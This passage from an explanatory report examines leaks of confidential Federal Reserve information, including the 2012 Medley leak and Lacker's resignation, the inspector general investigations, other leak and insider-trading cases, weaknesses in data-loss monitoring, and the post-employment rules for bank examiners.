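Lacker worded most of his statement carefully. He wrote that the analyst *could* have understood him as confirming the detail, which leaves open whether he meant to confirm it. Elsewhere he said more directly that he had "crossed the line to confirming information that should have remained confidential". He did not say what the detail was. The Intercept's *A Federal Reserve Bank Ignored Insider Trading Investigation When Re-Appointing Its President* identified it as the $45 billion of Treasury purchases, which is likely,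 although the unemployment threshold would also fit his description.

His failure to report the call may have done more harm than the call itself. If he had told the committee's staff that afternoon, they would have had a day's warning and could have published the minutes early, as the Fed did in April 2013 after an employee mistakenly emailed a draft to 154 people. That would have removed the clients' head start on the minutes, though not on the plans for December. The investigators would also have started with a date, an analyst's name and a specific fact to trace.

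### How silence confirms a fact

An analyst who has heard a rumour does not need an official to repeat it. She can state it as if it were common knowledge and listen to what happens. If the rumour is wrong, the official may sound puzzled or correct her. If it is right, he is more likely to let it pass and answer the rest of her question. Bayes' rule gives the effect on her confidence:

odds after the call = odds before the call × (chance of silence if the rumour is true ÷ chance of silence if it is false)

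Suppose the analyst thinks a rumour is 60 percent likely to be true, or odds of 3 to 2. She expects the official to let a true rumour pass 60 percent of the time and a false one only 20 percent of the time. If he lets it pass, her odds triple to 9 to 2, or about 82 percent. The numbers are invented, but a firm could become willing to print a shaky rumour in this way.

An official can guard against this by giving the same answer whatever the analyst says. If he always declines to discuss the committee's options, his refusal doesn't tell her whether a rumour is true. He has to decline even when the rumour is wrong, because if he corrects false rumours and says "no comment" to the rest, she can infer that the rest are true.

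An analyst who is trying to confirm something would do most of the talking in a private meeting with a Fed official, which undercuts a common defence of these meetings. Stephen Stanley, an economist at the brokerage Amherst Pierpont, told the Journal in 2015 that the analyst usually does 95 percent of the talking, by which he meant that the officials were being careful. Naked Capitalism quoted his remarks.

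### Who told the analyst first?

If Lacker's account is right, Schleiger already had the detail when she called him, so she must have got it from someone else or worked it out. Nicolaci da Costa (2017) made this point in *Lacker's resignation raises big question about the real Fed leaker* the day the news broke, when many headlines were treating Lacker as the leaker.

Schleiger could have worked out some of the report herself. She could have calculated the $45 billion by subtraction, and the Journal had already described the debate inside the committee. In a comment on Naked Capitalism's post, the reader who said he had worked at Medley argued that analysts are sometimes right through luck or good judgment, but even he thought this report seemed to cross the line. Guesswork is a poor explanation for the details about the staff paper and the late night. Schleiger also stated as fact what the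 minutes would contain, one day before they were released.

Naked Capitalism suspected that Lacker had told her more than he admitted, and compared his resignation to a plea bargain in which he confessed to the smallest possible breach. This is possible, since Lacker had already given one incomplete account. The public also has only his side of the call, because Medley did not answer questions that ProPublica asked about Medley's report for *Leak at Federal Reserve Revealed Confidential Bond-Buying Details*. But he repeated his account in 2015 to federal investigators, who could check it, and a lie to them could have sent him to prison.

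Schleiger most likely had at least one other source inside the Fed, and perhaps several who each gave her a small piece. The report covered the staff's drafting, the leaders' preferences and the contents of the minutes. Lacker would have known some of this, but he opposed the policy and worked in Richmond, so he was not the obvious person to ask what Bernanke and his closest colleagues were thinking.

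### Why an insider might talk

Officials can leak for reasons other than money. Vissing-Jorgensen, an economist who read decades of FOMC documents, thinks members often leak to win arguments inside the committee. Once investors expect a certain policy, the committee looks erratic if it chooses another, so a member who can shape those expectations gains influence over the decision.

She built a simple model of this with two policymakers, a "hawk" who wants a higher interest rate and a "dove" who wants a lower one. If neither discloses anything, the committee sets the average of the rates they want. If either discloses something, the result is

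rate chosen = α/(α+β) × average rate they want + β/(α+β) × average that the market believes they want

Here α is how much the policymakers care about getting the rate they want, and β is how much they dislike contradicting what they have led the market to believe. Suppose the hawk wants 2 percent, the dove wants 1 percent, and α and β are equal. Without leaks, they settle on 1.5 percent. If only the dove leaks, and selects facts that make investors think the average is 1 percent, the committee ends up at 1.25 percent. The hawk then has a reason to leak in the other direction. When they disagree strongly enough, both leak, their efforts cancel out, and the committee has less freedom to respond to new information, which leaves both worse off than if they had kept quiet.

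Vissing-Jorgensen thinks the Medley leak fits this account because Lacker was a hawk and the report discussed at length the conditions under which the Fed would change course. Hawks tended to prefer such conditions to a promise of low rates until a fixed date. But the report's main message was that more bond purchases were coming. Lacker opposed those purchases, and a dove would have had more reason to publicise them. If the leak was tactical, the model gives at least as much reason to suspect a dove as to suspect Lacker.

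Lacker may have had no tactical reason for talking to the analyst. An official might talk to an analyst to seem important, to do a favour for someone who shares useful gossip, or because the conversation drifts. He never gave a motive, and his account describes a lapse.

### The internal review

Bernanke raised the leaks at the committee's next meeting, on 23–24 October. He said they were "probably unintentional", according to the transcript, which the Fed published in January 2018. He thought good reporters had talked to a lot of people, but warned that leaks damaged the committee's reputation, according to Fox Business' *Possible Fed Leaks Prompted Warning From Bernanke in 2012*. He was giving his own impression three weeks after the report, before the review had produced any findings.

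He assigned the review to Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, and William English, the committee's secretary. Fox Business names the inspector general instead of Alvarez, probably by mistake, since the inspector general's papers show that his office learned of the leak from a tip. The difference matters because the inspector general is independent of the Fed's management and the general counsel is part of it.

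Reports differ on how many people were interviewed for the review. Reuters' *Fed staff review downplays 2012 leak* (2015) reported interviews with more than 300 people. ProPublica, working from the Fed's published summary, reported that staff had contacted 300 people and interviewed about 60. Bloomberg's *New Fed Documents Raise Questions Over How 2012 Leak Was Handled* also gives 60 interviews, and the inspector general later received a list of 60 names. The figure of 300 is therefore almost certainly the number of people asked for information, many of whom only filled in a questionnaire or handed over records.

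The staff collected emails and details of phone calls and personal contacts from 1 June to 3 October 2012, a period that included Lacker's call with Schleiger. Only a few people reported any contact with Schleiger, so Lacker should have been easy to pick out. But Alvarez did not learn that Schleiger had mentioned confidential information on the call, because Lacker left it out. A phone record could have shown only that the call took place.

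The committee discussed the leaks again in December, January and March. According to Vissing-Jorgensen, the March transcript covers the lack of results and Tarullo's worry that Board staff who served several governors might have divided loyalties. The Fed told ProPublica that it had found about nine pages on the leaks in the transcripts of four meetings, but it refused to release them before the usual five years had passed.

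Alvarez sent his report to the committee in mid-March 2013 without having found the source. The Fed published nothing about the review until March 2015, when it gave Congress a short summary. The summary described disclosures as "unintentional or careless", a phrase that later stories repeated. ProPublica read the phrase as describing what officials had told the Journal, while Reuters applied it to Medley as well. The summary's only conclusion about Medley was that Alvarez could not determine who was responsible, so he had little basis for judging whether that leak was intentional.

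ProPublica also asked why Alvarez had not called in anyone from outside. Alan Greenspan, an earlier chair, had asked the FBI for help with a leak in 1996, and the Fed contacted two market regulators after the mistaken email of April 2013. In 2012 the committee's rules did not yet require a referral to the inspector general, and the general counsel decided whether to make one.

### The inspector general's first investigation

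An anonymous complaint about the leak reached the OIG in February 2013, four months after Medley's report. The OIG opened an investigation in March and told Alvarez, who was still finishing his own. HuffPost (2015) reported that the Fed had not asked for the OIG's investigation, and that the OIG did not mention it in its regular reports to Congress.

The investigators learned that Schleiger and the Journal's reporter had often been in touch with committee members and senior staff. Because a call to an analyst was not unusual, the source was harder to find, and the investigators did not identify the person. In August 2014 an OIG memo recommended closing the case, and the OIG closed it on 1 December, the day press reports first made the leak widely known.

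Bloomberg obtained more than 400 pages of the OIG's papers in 2020, with many passages blacked out. According to the August 2014 memo, Fed officials had not cooperated with the OIG's requests for the internal review's notes and reports, or for access to staff. Officials also refused to give the OIG Alvarez's final report because it contained FOMC information that the OIG "was not entitled to receive".

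Alvarez and English told Bloomberg that they had cooperated fully and that the OIG had broader powers than they did. Alvarez added that the OIG could speak to any Board employee in Washington and that no interviews were blocked.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Alvarez's assurance covered interviews with Board employees, but not the notes, the final report, or staff at the Reserve Banks, where Lacker worked. The refusal to hand over the report also followed the rules of the time, which did not give the OIG access to FOMC information unless the chair or the committee made an exception. Bloomberg could not tell whether anyone had asked for an exception.

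The OIG's complaints have weaknesses too. In one memo, the OIG said the Fed had hampered the investigation by not reporting the leaks, but the anonymous tip reached the OIG before Alvarez had finished his review. Still, four months is a long time in a case that depends on what people remember of their phone calls. The rules also barred the OIG from seeing the information whose leak it was investigating, even though Medley's clients had already read some of it.

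### Congress and the criminal investigation

The press reports of December 2014 led members of Congress to look into the leak. Bernstein's *Warren and Cummings Press Federal Reserve on Leak Investigation* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings, both Democrats, had asked Alvarez for a briefing. Warren then questioned Yellen, by then the Fed's chair, at a Senate hearing. Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to Yellen and to the inspector general, Mark Bialek. Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, demanded documents and subpoenaed them in May 2015.

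The OIG had meanwhile reopened its case on 4 March 2015, according to Hensarling's letter to Yellen, described in Reuters' *Congressman says criminal probe opened into 2012 Fed leak* (2015). The OIG told the FBI that it had reopened the case because an anonymous letter accused someone at the Fed of leaking confidential information to Medley "and other firms" before the September decision. If this was true, the leak began earlier and reached more firms than Medley's report suggests. The Fed blacked out the accused person's name before releasing the papers, and Bloomberg could not identify the person.

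This time, the FBI, federal prosecutors in New York and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures markets, joined the OIG's investigation. The Intercept reported that the criminal inquiry followed a referral from the CFTC. Officials from all four bodies interviewed Lacker in 2015, and he told them what he had left out in 2012.

Medley considered itself a news organisation, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make journalists reveal their sources. This obstacle did not arise in the Goldman case. The Intercept thought the claim was weak, since Medley sold research to investors, but reported that it had hampered the investigation. A prosecutor would also have struggled to build a case on Lacker's silence, because he had handed over no document and nothing on the public record shows that he gained from the call.

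Lacker kept his post for well over a year after that interview. In December 2015 the Richmond Fed's directors voted unanimously to reappoint him, and three weeks later their chair sent the Board a second letter about his performance. No other Reserve Bank that reappointed its president that year sent a second letter. Fed Up, a group that campaigns for more public control of the Fed, obtained a copy with almost everything blacked out. It suspected that the directors had learned of the investigation, which is only a guess, though a reasonable one. The Board approved the reappointment by February 2016. When Lacker resigned, the Richmond Fed said that its directors had acted once they knew the outcome of the investigations.

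Bialek (2017), in *Statement From Mark Bialek*, announced on the day of the resignation that the OIG would conclude its investigation, but he published no findings with it. Prosecutors did not charge Lacker, and by January 2018 they had charged no one else, according to Fox Business. Nobody accused Medley, the Journal or their employees of wrongdoing. The OIG's papers, which came out more than seven years after the report, did not identify Schleiger's first source or the Journal's.

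## Are these isolated cases, and can the Fed detect leaks?

The Goldman and Medley leaks were not isolated. In at least five other episodes since 2011, confidential Fed information got out early, reached outsiders or was used by an insider for their own trading. The OIG has also described two departing employees who may have taken files with them. The Board's software flags a lot of suspicious copying, but staff have sometimes failed to find out what a person copied or where it went.

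### Minutes released too early

Shortly after 2 pm on 9 April 2013, an official in the Board's Congressional Liaison Office emailed the minutes of the March FOMC meeting to the office's contact list. The Fed was due to publish them at 2 pm the next day. The 154 recipients included people at Wall Street banks, trade groups and congressional offices, according to American Banker's *Fed Watchdog Urges Central Bank to Safeguard Embargoed Releases*.

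The Federal Reserve OIG's *Board Should Strengthen Controls over the Handling of the Federal Open Market* (2013) explains how this happened. A small group of Board staff received the approved minutes a day in advance to prepare them for publication, and the official got a copy from someone in that group. Another Board official noticed the email the next morning. The Fed then published the minutes at 9 am, about 19 hours after the recipients got them.

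The Board logged everyone who downloaded the minutes from its publication system, but the log could not show what they did with their copies. The liaison office had no written procedures for its contact list, and the Board gave staff no specific training on handling FOMC information. The Federal Reserve OIG made four recommendations to fix these and related problems, and the Board accepted them.

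Bernanke asked the OIG to review the incident before the minutes were public, which he had not done after the Medley leak six months earlier. The 2013 mistake was much easier to investigate because the email recorded the sender, the time and every recipient.

A smaller slip followed on 19 August 2015, when Bloomberg ran a headline about FOMC material 24 minutes early and markets reacted at once, according to Nextgov's *Can the Fed do a better job protecting embargoed economic data?* (2016). Reporters could read some Fed releases in advance in locked rooms, on condition that they published nothing before a set time. The OIG visited several of these rooms and found no metal detectors to catch hidden phones. Staff also could not be sure that reporters had no wireless signal.

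### Carmen Segarra's recordings

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in late 2011 to examine Goldman's legal and compliance work, and dismissed her in May 2012. While there, she used a small audio recorder to secretly record about 46 hours of meetings. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and had dismissed her because she refused. The New York Fed denied this.

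She sued in October 2013. A federal judge dismissed the suit the following April on legal grounds, without deciding whether her account was true. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings on 26 September 2014. By coincidence, a Goldman partner opened Bansal's attachment the same day.

Unlike the other leakers, Segarra released information to show that the New York Fed was too deferential to a bank it supervised, and the public had an interest in knowing whether that was true. Her recordings also captured examiners' private discussions about the bank, which the rules on confidential supervisory information (CSI) are meant to protect. Keeping examinations secret also hides the regulator's own failures, so some leaks will come from staff who think the internal channels do not work.

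The recordings became public because she released them. A recorder that never connects to the New York Fed's network leaves no trace on it for a security team to find.

### Robert Brian Thompson's trades

Robert Brian Thompson, who supervised bank examiners at the Richmond Fed, used CSI to trade in the securities of banks it oversaw, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors said he made 69 trades in seven listed financial institutions between October 2020 and February 2024, for a profit of about $770,000. He pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading and to making false statements, having concealed his investments from his employer.

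Thompson traded on confidential information for more than three years and did not need to send anyone a document to do it. An employer can catch this kind of misuse only by comparing what its staff know with what they trade, and Thompson had falsified the disclosures needed for that comparison.

The Fed's trading rules also don't cover many of the people who see confidential information about interest rates. The Fed tightened the rules in 2021, but mainly for senior officials. The OIG later found that only 44 of the 89 people at the September 2022 FOMC meeting were subject to the tighter rules, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Watchdog Recommends More Staff Be Covered by Trading Rules* (2023). Jerome Powell, then the chair, agreed to consider extending them.

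### John Rogers and Chinese intelligence

John Harold Rogers was a senior adviser in the Board's Division of International Finance from 2010 to 2021, with access to restricted FOMC material. *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, is the fullest official summary of the case against him. Prosecutors said that in 2017 he began a secret relationship with Hummin Lee, a Chinese intelligence operative he had met at a conference in China. He met Lee and Lee's associates in hotel rooms in China, supposedly to teach classes, and passed on information Lee had asked for.

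Prosecutors said Rogers printed restricted documents to take to China, and that he deleted the classification markings from other files and then sent those to his private email address. A few days before he met Lee, they said, he also shared sensitive information with an academic at Shanghai's Fudan University. They said he received university posts and substantial sums of money in return. China held roughly $1.5 trillion of US Treasury securities, so advance notice of interest rate decisions could have been worth a great deal to it.

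OIG investigators interviewed Rogers on 4 February 2020, about three years after the relationship began. They asked whether he had ever shared restricted Fed information outside the Board, and he answered "Never."

On 3 February 2026 a jury convicted him of making false statements to the investigators. It acquitted him of the more serious charge, conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to *Fed* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. On 15 July Judge Dabney Friedrich sentenced him to 38 months in prison, followed by 12 months of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 60 months.

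The two verdicts are compatible because a jury can conclude that a man lied about sharing restricted information without concluding that he agreed with others to steal trade secrets for a foreign government. The prosecutors' announcement describes the alleged espionage at length but omits the acquittal. The OIG has since stated as fact that a retired employee shared FOMC information with Chinese operatives. It is reasonable to believe that Rogers passed on restricted information, but he was not convicted of spying.

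### What monitoring software can catch

The Board's main technical defence is data loss prevention (DLP) software. Such software typically checks emails, uploads, printing and copies to portable drives for signs of sensitive content, such as a label, a phrase or a file from a restricted folder. When it finds a match, it can block the transfer or create an alert. A person then has to decide whether the alert matters.

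Data loss prevention (DLP) software could have flagged the minutes as they left the Board in April 2013, or the files that Gross emailed to Bansal from the New York Fed. It would have had more trouble detecting Rogers's documents, because he removed the markings from some of them. It could not have detected spoken tips, Segarra's audio recordings or Thompson's trades on what he knew.

People exposed most of these leaks, including the early minutes and the Goldman documents. The monitoring software can still help by recording transfers that no colleague sees, but how much it helps depends on what staff do with the alerts.

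### Four programmes and no budget

The OIG examined how the Board handles insider risk between March 2025 and March 2026, and issued its findings on 15 July 2026, the day of Rogers's sentencing. It found four programmes in four divisions, with nobody in charge of all of them. These are the resources that the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General listed for each:

| Programme | What it protects | Dedicated staff | Dedicated budget |
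|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and insider risk group | Classified information | 3 part-time | None |
| Division of Information Technology (IT) | Board information generally, including personal data | 5 full-time | None |
| FOMC Secretariat | FOMC information at the Board and the Reserve Banks | 0.35 of a full-time post | None |
| Division of Supervision and Regulation | CSI at the Board and the Reserve Banks | 1 full-time | None |

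In a 40-hour week, 0.35 of a post is 14 hours, which leaves little time to review incidents across the Board and twelve Reserve Banks. The figure somewhat understates the protection of FOMC information, since the secretariat also relies on the IT division's monitoring tools and can call on other divisions when an incident is serious.

The division of labour also makes patterns hard to see. The IT staff can see that someone is copying files, but none of the programmes has ready access to all the information relevant to an incident. For example, the Board collects some information on employees' travel but has no process for sharing it among the divisions that could use it. FOMC Secretariat staff told the OIG that travel information would help them restrict a person's access during a trip abroad and interpret any alerts.

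The Board has no agreed list of the assets it most needs to protect. Senior officials named different assets to the OIG, including Class I FOMC information, the global dollar payment system, banknotes and the accounts the Fed keeps for foreign central banks. In one recent incident, the material that left the Board included confidential briefing books for people nominated as governors.

The OIG had warned the Board about this in 2016, when it recommended that the Board assess the risk and, where appropriate, develop an agency-wide strategy for protecting sensitive unclassified information from insiders. The Board did not hire an outside firm to develop such a strategy until November 2024, and the recommendation was still open in July 2026.

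The delay was partly cultural. A senior official told the OIG that the Board had resisted a comprehensive programme because the existing approach let each division respond according to its own needs. The outside firm found that staff tended to see monitoring for insider risk as punitive or unnecessary. It linked this to the academic character of the Board's work and the benefits of dealing with foreign nationals.

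These concerns have some merit. The Board's economists share data, travel to conferences and write papers with people at foreign universities as a normal part of research, and a programme that treated all of this as suspicious would make them worse at their jobs. The OIG accepted that a central programme would need fair procedures and protection for civil liberties. But a division that handles its own alerts has to judge colleagues whose work it values, and it may not know about similar alerts elsewhere.

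The OIG compared the Board's arrangements with a list of recommended practices and with those of one unnamed financial regulator that has a central programme. The comparison is good evidence that the Board's arrangements could be better developed, but it does not show how many leaks a central programme would prevent, because the OIG did not compare leaks at agencies with and without one.

The OIG also did not assess the Reserve Banks' own programmes, although Gross, Lacker, Segarra and Thompson all worked at Reserve Banks. A separate review by the Board division that oversees Reserve Bank operations found similar gaps at the Reserve Banks. It called for common standards and a way to share information about staff who leave. In one example from the OIG, an employee left the Board after officials had identified serious concerns about insider risk. Two Reserve Banks then considered the former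 employee for jobs, one of their presidents met the person, and a third Reserve Bank hosted a presentation of the person's research.

### The departing employee with 8,000 alerts

In 2022 an employee told the Board that they planned to leave. In a little over a month, the employee triggered more than 8,000 data loss prevention (DLP) alerts and uploaded 45 gigabytes of data to an unsecure cloud service. The IT staff alerted the employee's division, but the activity continued, and the employee later emailed files to several recipients in China.

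Staff from the IT division, the Legal Division, Records Management and the employee's own division met to discuss it. The employee's division decided the work was routine, and the Board took no action. It did not convene its Core Response Group, the senior committee for serious security incidents, which includes the inspector general. The OIG learned of the case afterwards.

The division's innocent explanation may have been right. More than 200 alerts a day suggest bulk copying rather than a series of separate decisions to take secrets, and an economist who is about to leave might well copy years of data and correspond with co-authors in China. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (OIG) did not claim that the files were confidential. But the explanation came from the employee's own colleagues, and nobody independent tested it while the employee was still at the Board. In several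 of the incidents it described, including some where it could not establish wrongdoing, the OIG thought the Board should have inquired further before the person left.

### The retiring employee with 279 alerts

In September 2026 the OIG issued an urgent alert about another former employee, before finishing a wider audit of how the Board handles departing staff. The employee had worked in the Division of International Finance, Rogers's old division, and retired in July 2024.

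Three years earlier, in 2021, security staff found that the employee had copied hundreds of FOMC files to an unencrypted USB drive, according to FedScoop's *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds*. The employee said the drive had seemed to be encrypted. A supervisor verbally advised the employee to use an encrypted drive, and nobody documented the advice.

In 2023 the employee tried to email FOMC information to a personal account, but the Board's IT staff blocked the attempt. The employee said it was inadvertent. Later that year, alerts suggested that the employee had copied 83 sensitive FOMC files to another unencrypted drive. Three seemed to contain information in the committee's restricted classes, but reviewers concluded that those alerts were false and that the files were already public.

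The employee's activity triggered 279 alerts in the final 90 days. They printed material, copied data into a notepad application, emailed potentially sensitive information to several personal addresses and moved files to an unencrypted Board-issued drive. Derby (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Fed watchdog flags apparent data breaches by retiring staff member*, that some of the alerts came three days before what the OIG understood to be a personal trip to a country on the Board's restricted list. The employee later took a separate month-long trip abroad. They had not asked permission to remove the information, despite earlier warnings about bulk transfers and unencrypted drives.

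News reports agree that there were 279 alerts but differ on how many concerned the FOMC. FedScoop counted 111 that potentially involved sensitive FOMC material and another 40 that might have involved restricted Board documents. The conservative outlet PJ Media's *279 Security Alerts Later, the Fed Still Didn't Know What Walked Out* (2026) put the FOMC number at 139. Some headlines called the files "classified", which most likely refers to the committee's own classification grades rather than to national security secrets.

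The OIG said many of the alerts were false positives. This is plausible for someone whose research analysed FOMC material that had once been confidential. Published documents can keep their old confidentiality markings, and software that looks for those markings may flag them.

The OIG's investigators decided they did not have enough evidence to open a misconduct case. Derby reported that it was unclear from the available records what the employee had removed, so the decision does not rule out that the employee took confidential information. Better records might have either cleared the employee or supported a case.

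The Board could have settled much of this in the summer of 2024, when it could still inspect the employee's drives and ask about each file. The OIG learned of the case only in July 2025, a year after the employee retired, and by then the Board had not fully recovered the information. According to FedScoop, the OIG said the failures involved "a collective lack of action across multiple divisions".

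An earlier OIG audit also found weaknesses in the software, concluding in 2024 that the Board's DLP tool did not effectively protect sensitive data from accidental or malicious removal, according to PJ Media. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should More Effectively Manage and Secure Its Inventory* (2026) reports that a few former employees still had Board laptops when the OIG checked, and that 677 other laptops had sat in storage for eight months without appearing in the inventory.

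### What the Board has promised to fix

The Board accepted all nine recommendations in the July report. It set these target dates:

| Promised step | Target |
|---|---|
| Create a central office, with a steering committee, to collect and analyse warnings about insiders | End of 2026 |
| Set rules for sharing information and give the office access to federal intelligence reports | End of 2026 |
| Write common procedures, including when to refer a case to the OIG or the FBI | End of 2026 |
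| Improve reporting channels for staff, with an anonymous option | End of 2026 |
| Train the office's analysts, and require insider risk training for all Board staff | End of 2026 |
| List the Board's critical assets and assess the risks to them | March 2027 |
| Develop measures of how well the programme works | End of 2027 |

The first five rows cover seven of the nine recommendations. As of early October 2026, their deadline had not passed, and the OIG had not published confirmation that the Board had completed any of them. In March 2026, before the report, the Board moved the supervision division's incident team into the IT division, which puts two of the four programmes in the same division.

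The Board also accepted the September alert's nine recommendations. They include telling security staff promptly when someone is leaving, resolving DLP alerts before the person leaves, tightening control of portable drives and recording how each alert was settled. The Board said it had already taken steps to explain its data policies better and was working on how it handles violations, according to The Straits Times' *US Fed watchdog flags apparent data breaches by retiring staff member*.

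The Board's recent record on information security is a reason for caution. In October the OIG rated the Board's overall programme 2 out of 5, down from 3 in 2025 and 4 in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations*. A tougher scoring method explains part of the fall. The OIG praised the Board's investment in security tools but found that it enforced its policies inconsistently and had left earlier recommendations unresolved.

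### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

It would be useful to know how often people with access to Fed secrets leak them. The known cases cannot answer this. A leak rate would have to come from a calculation like this one:

leaks per person per year = known leaks ÷ (people with access × years × share of leaks that become known)

We can count only the known leaks, and the total depends on what counts as a leak. Bansal and Gross's scheme could be one leak or about 20. Thompson misused confidential information but, as far as anyone has shown, didn't pass it to anyone else. Segarra and the mistaken email of 2013 belong in a count of how often secrets get out, but perhaps not in a count of how often staff betray a bank's secrets.

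The number of people with access is known only for certain places and dates. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that 390 people could open a repository holding some confidential FOMC documents. The January 2026 figures on eligibility cover the Board's workforce but not the Reserve Banks. These figures don't show how many people joined or left over the years, and former employees remember what they learned long after their access ends.

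The share of leaks that become known is harder still to estimate. Suppose investigators know of 10 leaks over 10 years, and 1,000 people had access throughout. If every leak became known, the rate would be one leak per 1,000 people per year. If only one leak in ten became known, it would be one per 100. If 3,000 people had access and every leak became known, it would be one per 3,000. These assumptions are invented but plausible, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of up to 30.

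Leaks can take years to become public, which makes recent years look safer than they were. Rogers's relationship with Lee began in 2017, and the jury reached its verdict in 2026. Thompson traded for more than three years before he pleaded guilty. Leaks that began in 2025 may not become public until the 2030s, so a fall in the number of recent cases would not show that security had improved.

The known leaks may also be unusual. Bansal and the analyst at Medley both put confidential details in writing. A careful official who tells a friend one fact over lunch would leave much less for an investigator to find. The public cases are therefore better evidence of how leakers get caught than of how most leaks happen.

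Counting alerts would not show how many leaks the Board misses. One employee triggered more than 8,000 alerts in 2022 that the Board attributed to routine work, while Lacker's call to Medley's analyst would have triggered none. The Board could measure its detection rate for files by asking trusted staff to send out dummy files and counting how many its security team investigates. This test would not cover leaks through conversation.

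## Does movement of staff between regulators and banks cause leaks?

Moves between regulators and banks sometimes lead to leaks. Bansal's move to Goldman gave him a reason to want examination papers, and his friend Gross could still get them. But researchers haven't measured how often this happens, and most of the known leaks of Fed information didn't involve anyone who left to work for a bank. US law makes some examiners wait a year before joining a bank they oversaw, but the rule is mainly meant to stop them from getting too close to one bank and does little to protect secrets.

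### What an examiner takes along

A departing examiner has general skills, such as reading a loan book or spotting a weak risk committee, which any employer may pay for. The examiner also remembers confidential information, such as a bank's rating or the loans that worried the examination team, and usually still has friends at the regulator who keep learning more.

When an examiner moves to a bank, it can be hard to separate their skill from the confidential information they learned. Under the Board's regulation as it stood in 2014, confidential supervisory information (CSI) included examination reports and "any information derived from, related to, or contained in such reports", according to the OFIA ruling. A fact that an examiner remembers can therefore be as confidential as a page they photocopied. But someone who has examined banks for seven years can't forget what examiners look for,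 and that knowledge is part of their skill.

The confidential information that former examiners remember also goes out of date, because examiners return to most banks every 12 to 18 months and rate them again, but friends can supply newer information. Bansal left the New York Fed in March 2014 and heard in September that Bank A's management rating would not go up, so he could hardly have learned this while he worked there.

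Most of the Goldman leak seems to have come through friends. Inquirer Business reported that Gross emailed material to Bansal's personal address, and that Bansal forwarded it to his work address and to colleagues. A ban on taking documents would have covered anything Bansal kept from his old job, but not the files Gross sent him months after he left.

### The one-year bar

Congress created the waiting period in 2004, and it took effect in December 2005 as section 1820(k) of title 12 of the US Code. According to the text on govinfo, it applies to people who served as the senior examiner of a particular bank or holding company, with "continuing, broad responsibility" for examining it, for at least two of their last twelve months at the regulator. For a year after leaving, they may not knowingly accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director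 or consultant. Examiners who break the rule face an industry ban of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The head of the agency can waive the rule by certifying in writing that the waiver would not affect the integrity of supervision.

The one-year post-employment bar for senior examiners leaves out many people who know a bank's confidential information. According to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), it does not cover examiners who lead a review of one area, such as credit risk or computer systems, but not the whole examination, those who make only short visits to a bank, or those who divide their time among several banks. Even a covered examiner may go straight to work for a sister company of the bank they oversaw.

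The agencies reasoned that someone who leads only a targeted review is unlikely to form a close relationship with the bank. This makes sense for preventing favouritism but less sense for protecting secrets, because a specialist who spends three weeks on a bank's worst loans may learn more information that a rival would pay for than the person in charge of the whole examination does.

WealthBriefingAsia's *Goldman Sachs Fined $50 Million Over Ex-Employee's Theft Of Regulatory, Confidential Data* reports that Bansal had been Bank A's central point of contact, the Fed's main supervisor for a bank. The bar therefore applied to him, but it still allowed him to join Goldman because Goldman was only advising Bank A and did not control it.

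Whether Bansal could work on Bank A's affairs at Goldman depended on the meaning of "consultant". The statute counts a person as a bank's consultant only if they "directly" work on matters for it. The word "directly" fits the narrow reading that Goldman's lawyers adopted. But the agencies wrote in 2005 that a former senior examiner could join a firm that worked for the bank as long as they took no part in that work during the year. On their reading, Bansal should not have joined the call about Bank A on his first day.

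The bar, as the agencies read it, would have kept Bansal from working on Bank A's affairs if it had been followed, but it did not cover his work for other banks or restrict his contact with Gross. The statute also doesn't require a new employer to tell the regulator what a former examiner is working on, so the New York Fed had no automatic way to learn that Goldman had assigned Bansal to Bank A.

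Another rule prohibits Reserve Bank examiners from working on matters involving a firm where they are seeking a job. The Federal Reserve Board reminded staff of this rule when the one-year bar was new. The rule would not have stopped Bansal, who applied to Goldman after he left the New York Fed.

### The changes of 2016 and 2021

In November 2016, three months after it fined Goldman, the Board extended the bar to more examiners. It had applied mainly to central points of contact at firms with more than $10 billion in assets. From January 2017 it also covered deputy central points of contact, enterprise risk officers, team leaders and some other senior supervisors, which raised the number of examiners covered from about 100 to about 250 (Federal Reserve Board, 2016). Senior examiners responsible for several unaffiliated banks remained exempt, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The old rule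 already covered Bansal, so the change would not have affected him.

From December 2016, the Board also barred Reserve Bank officers (the senior staff) from representing a bank or any other third party before Fed staff for a year after leaving. Reserve Bank employees could not discuss official business with them during that year.

This rule is more relevant to the Goldman leak, because it limits what people still at the Fed may say to those who have left. It is also easier to follow than a general duty of secrecy, because it covers all official business, so employees don't have to decide which facts are confidential. At a dinner like Bansal's on 23 September, a former colleague could have used the rule as a polite reason to change the subject.

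But the rule probably would not have applied to Bansal. Published accounts describe him as an examiner, and none calls him an officer. Even if it had, it might not have deterred Gross, who was already breaking a criminal law by sending Bansal files.

The Board has since defined the one-year bar more precisely, and in places more narrowly. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve Board's Office of Inspector General published *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners*. The Board issued new guidance in July 2021, titled *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners and Work Paper Reviews*. Examiners now count as senior only if they have a leading role in setting a bank's ratings and expect to spend more than 70 percent of their time on that bank for at least two consecutive months. At the largest and most complex banks, the bar covers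 only the head and deputy head of the Fed's team. The underlying regulation was still in force in February 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

The 2021 guidance also requires Reserve Banks to review the work of any examiner, senior or not, who joins a bank after examining it in their last year on the job. Staff who took no part in the examination do the review within 60 days. They check whether the examiner went easy on the future employer, such as by removing a proposed criticism without good reason. The reviewers do not have to check whether the examiner copied files before leaving. Bansal's move would probably not have prompted a review, since there is no sign that he had examined Goldman.

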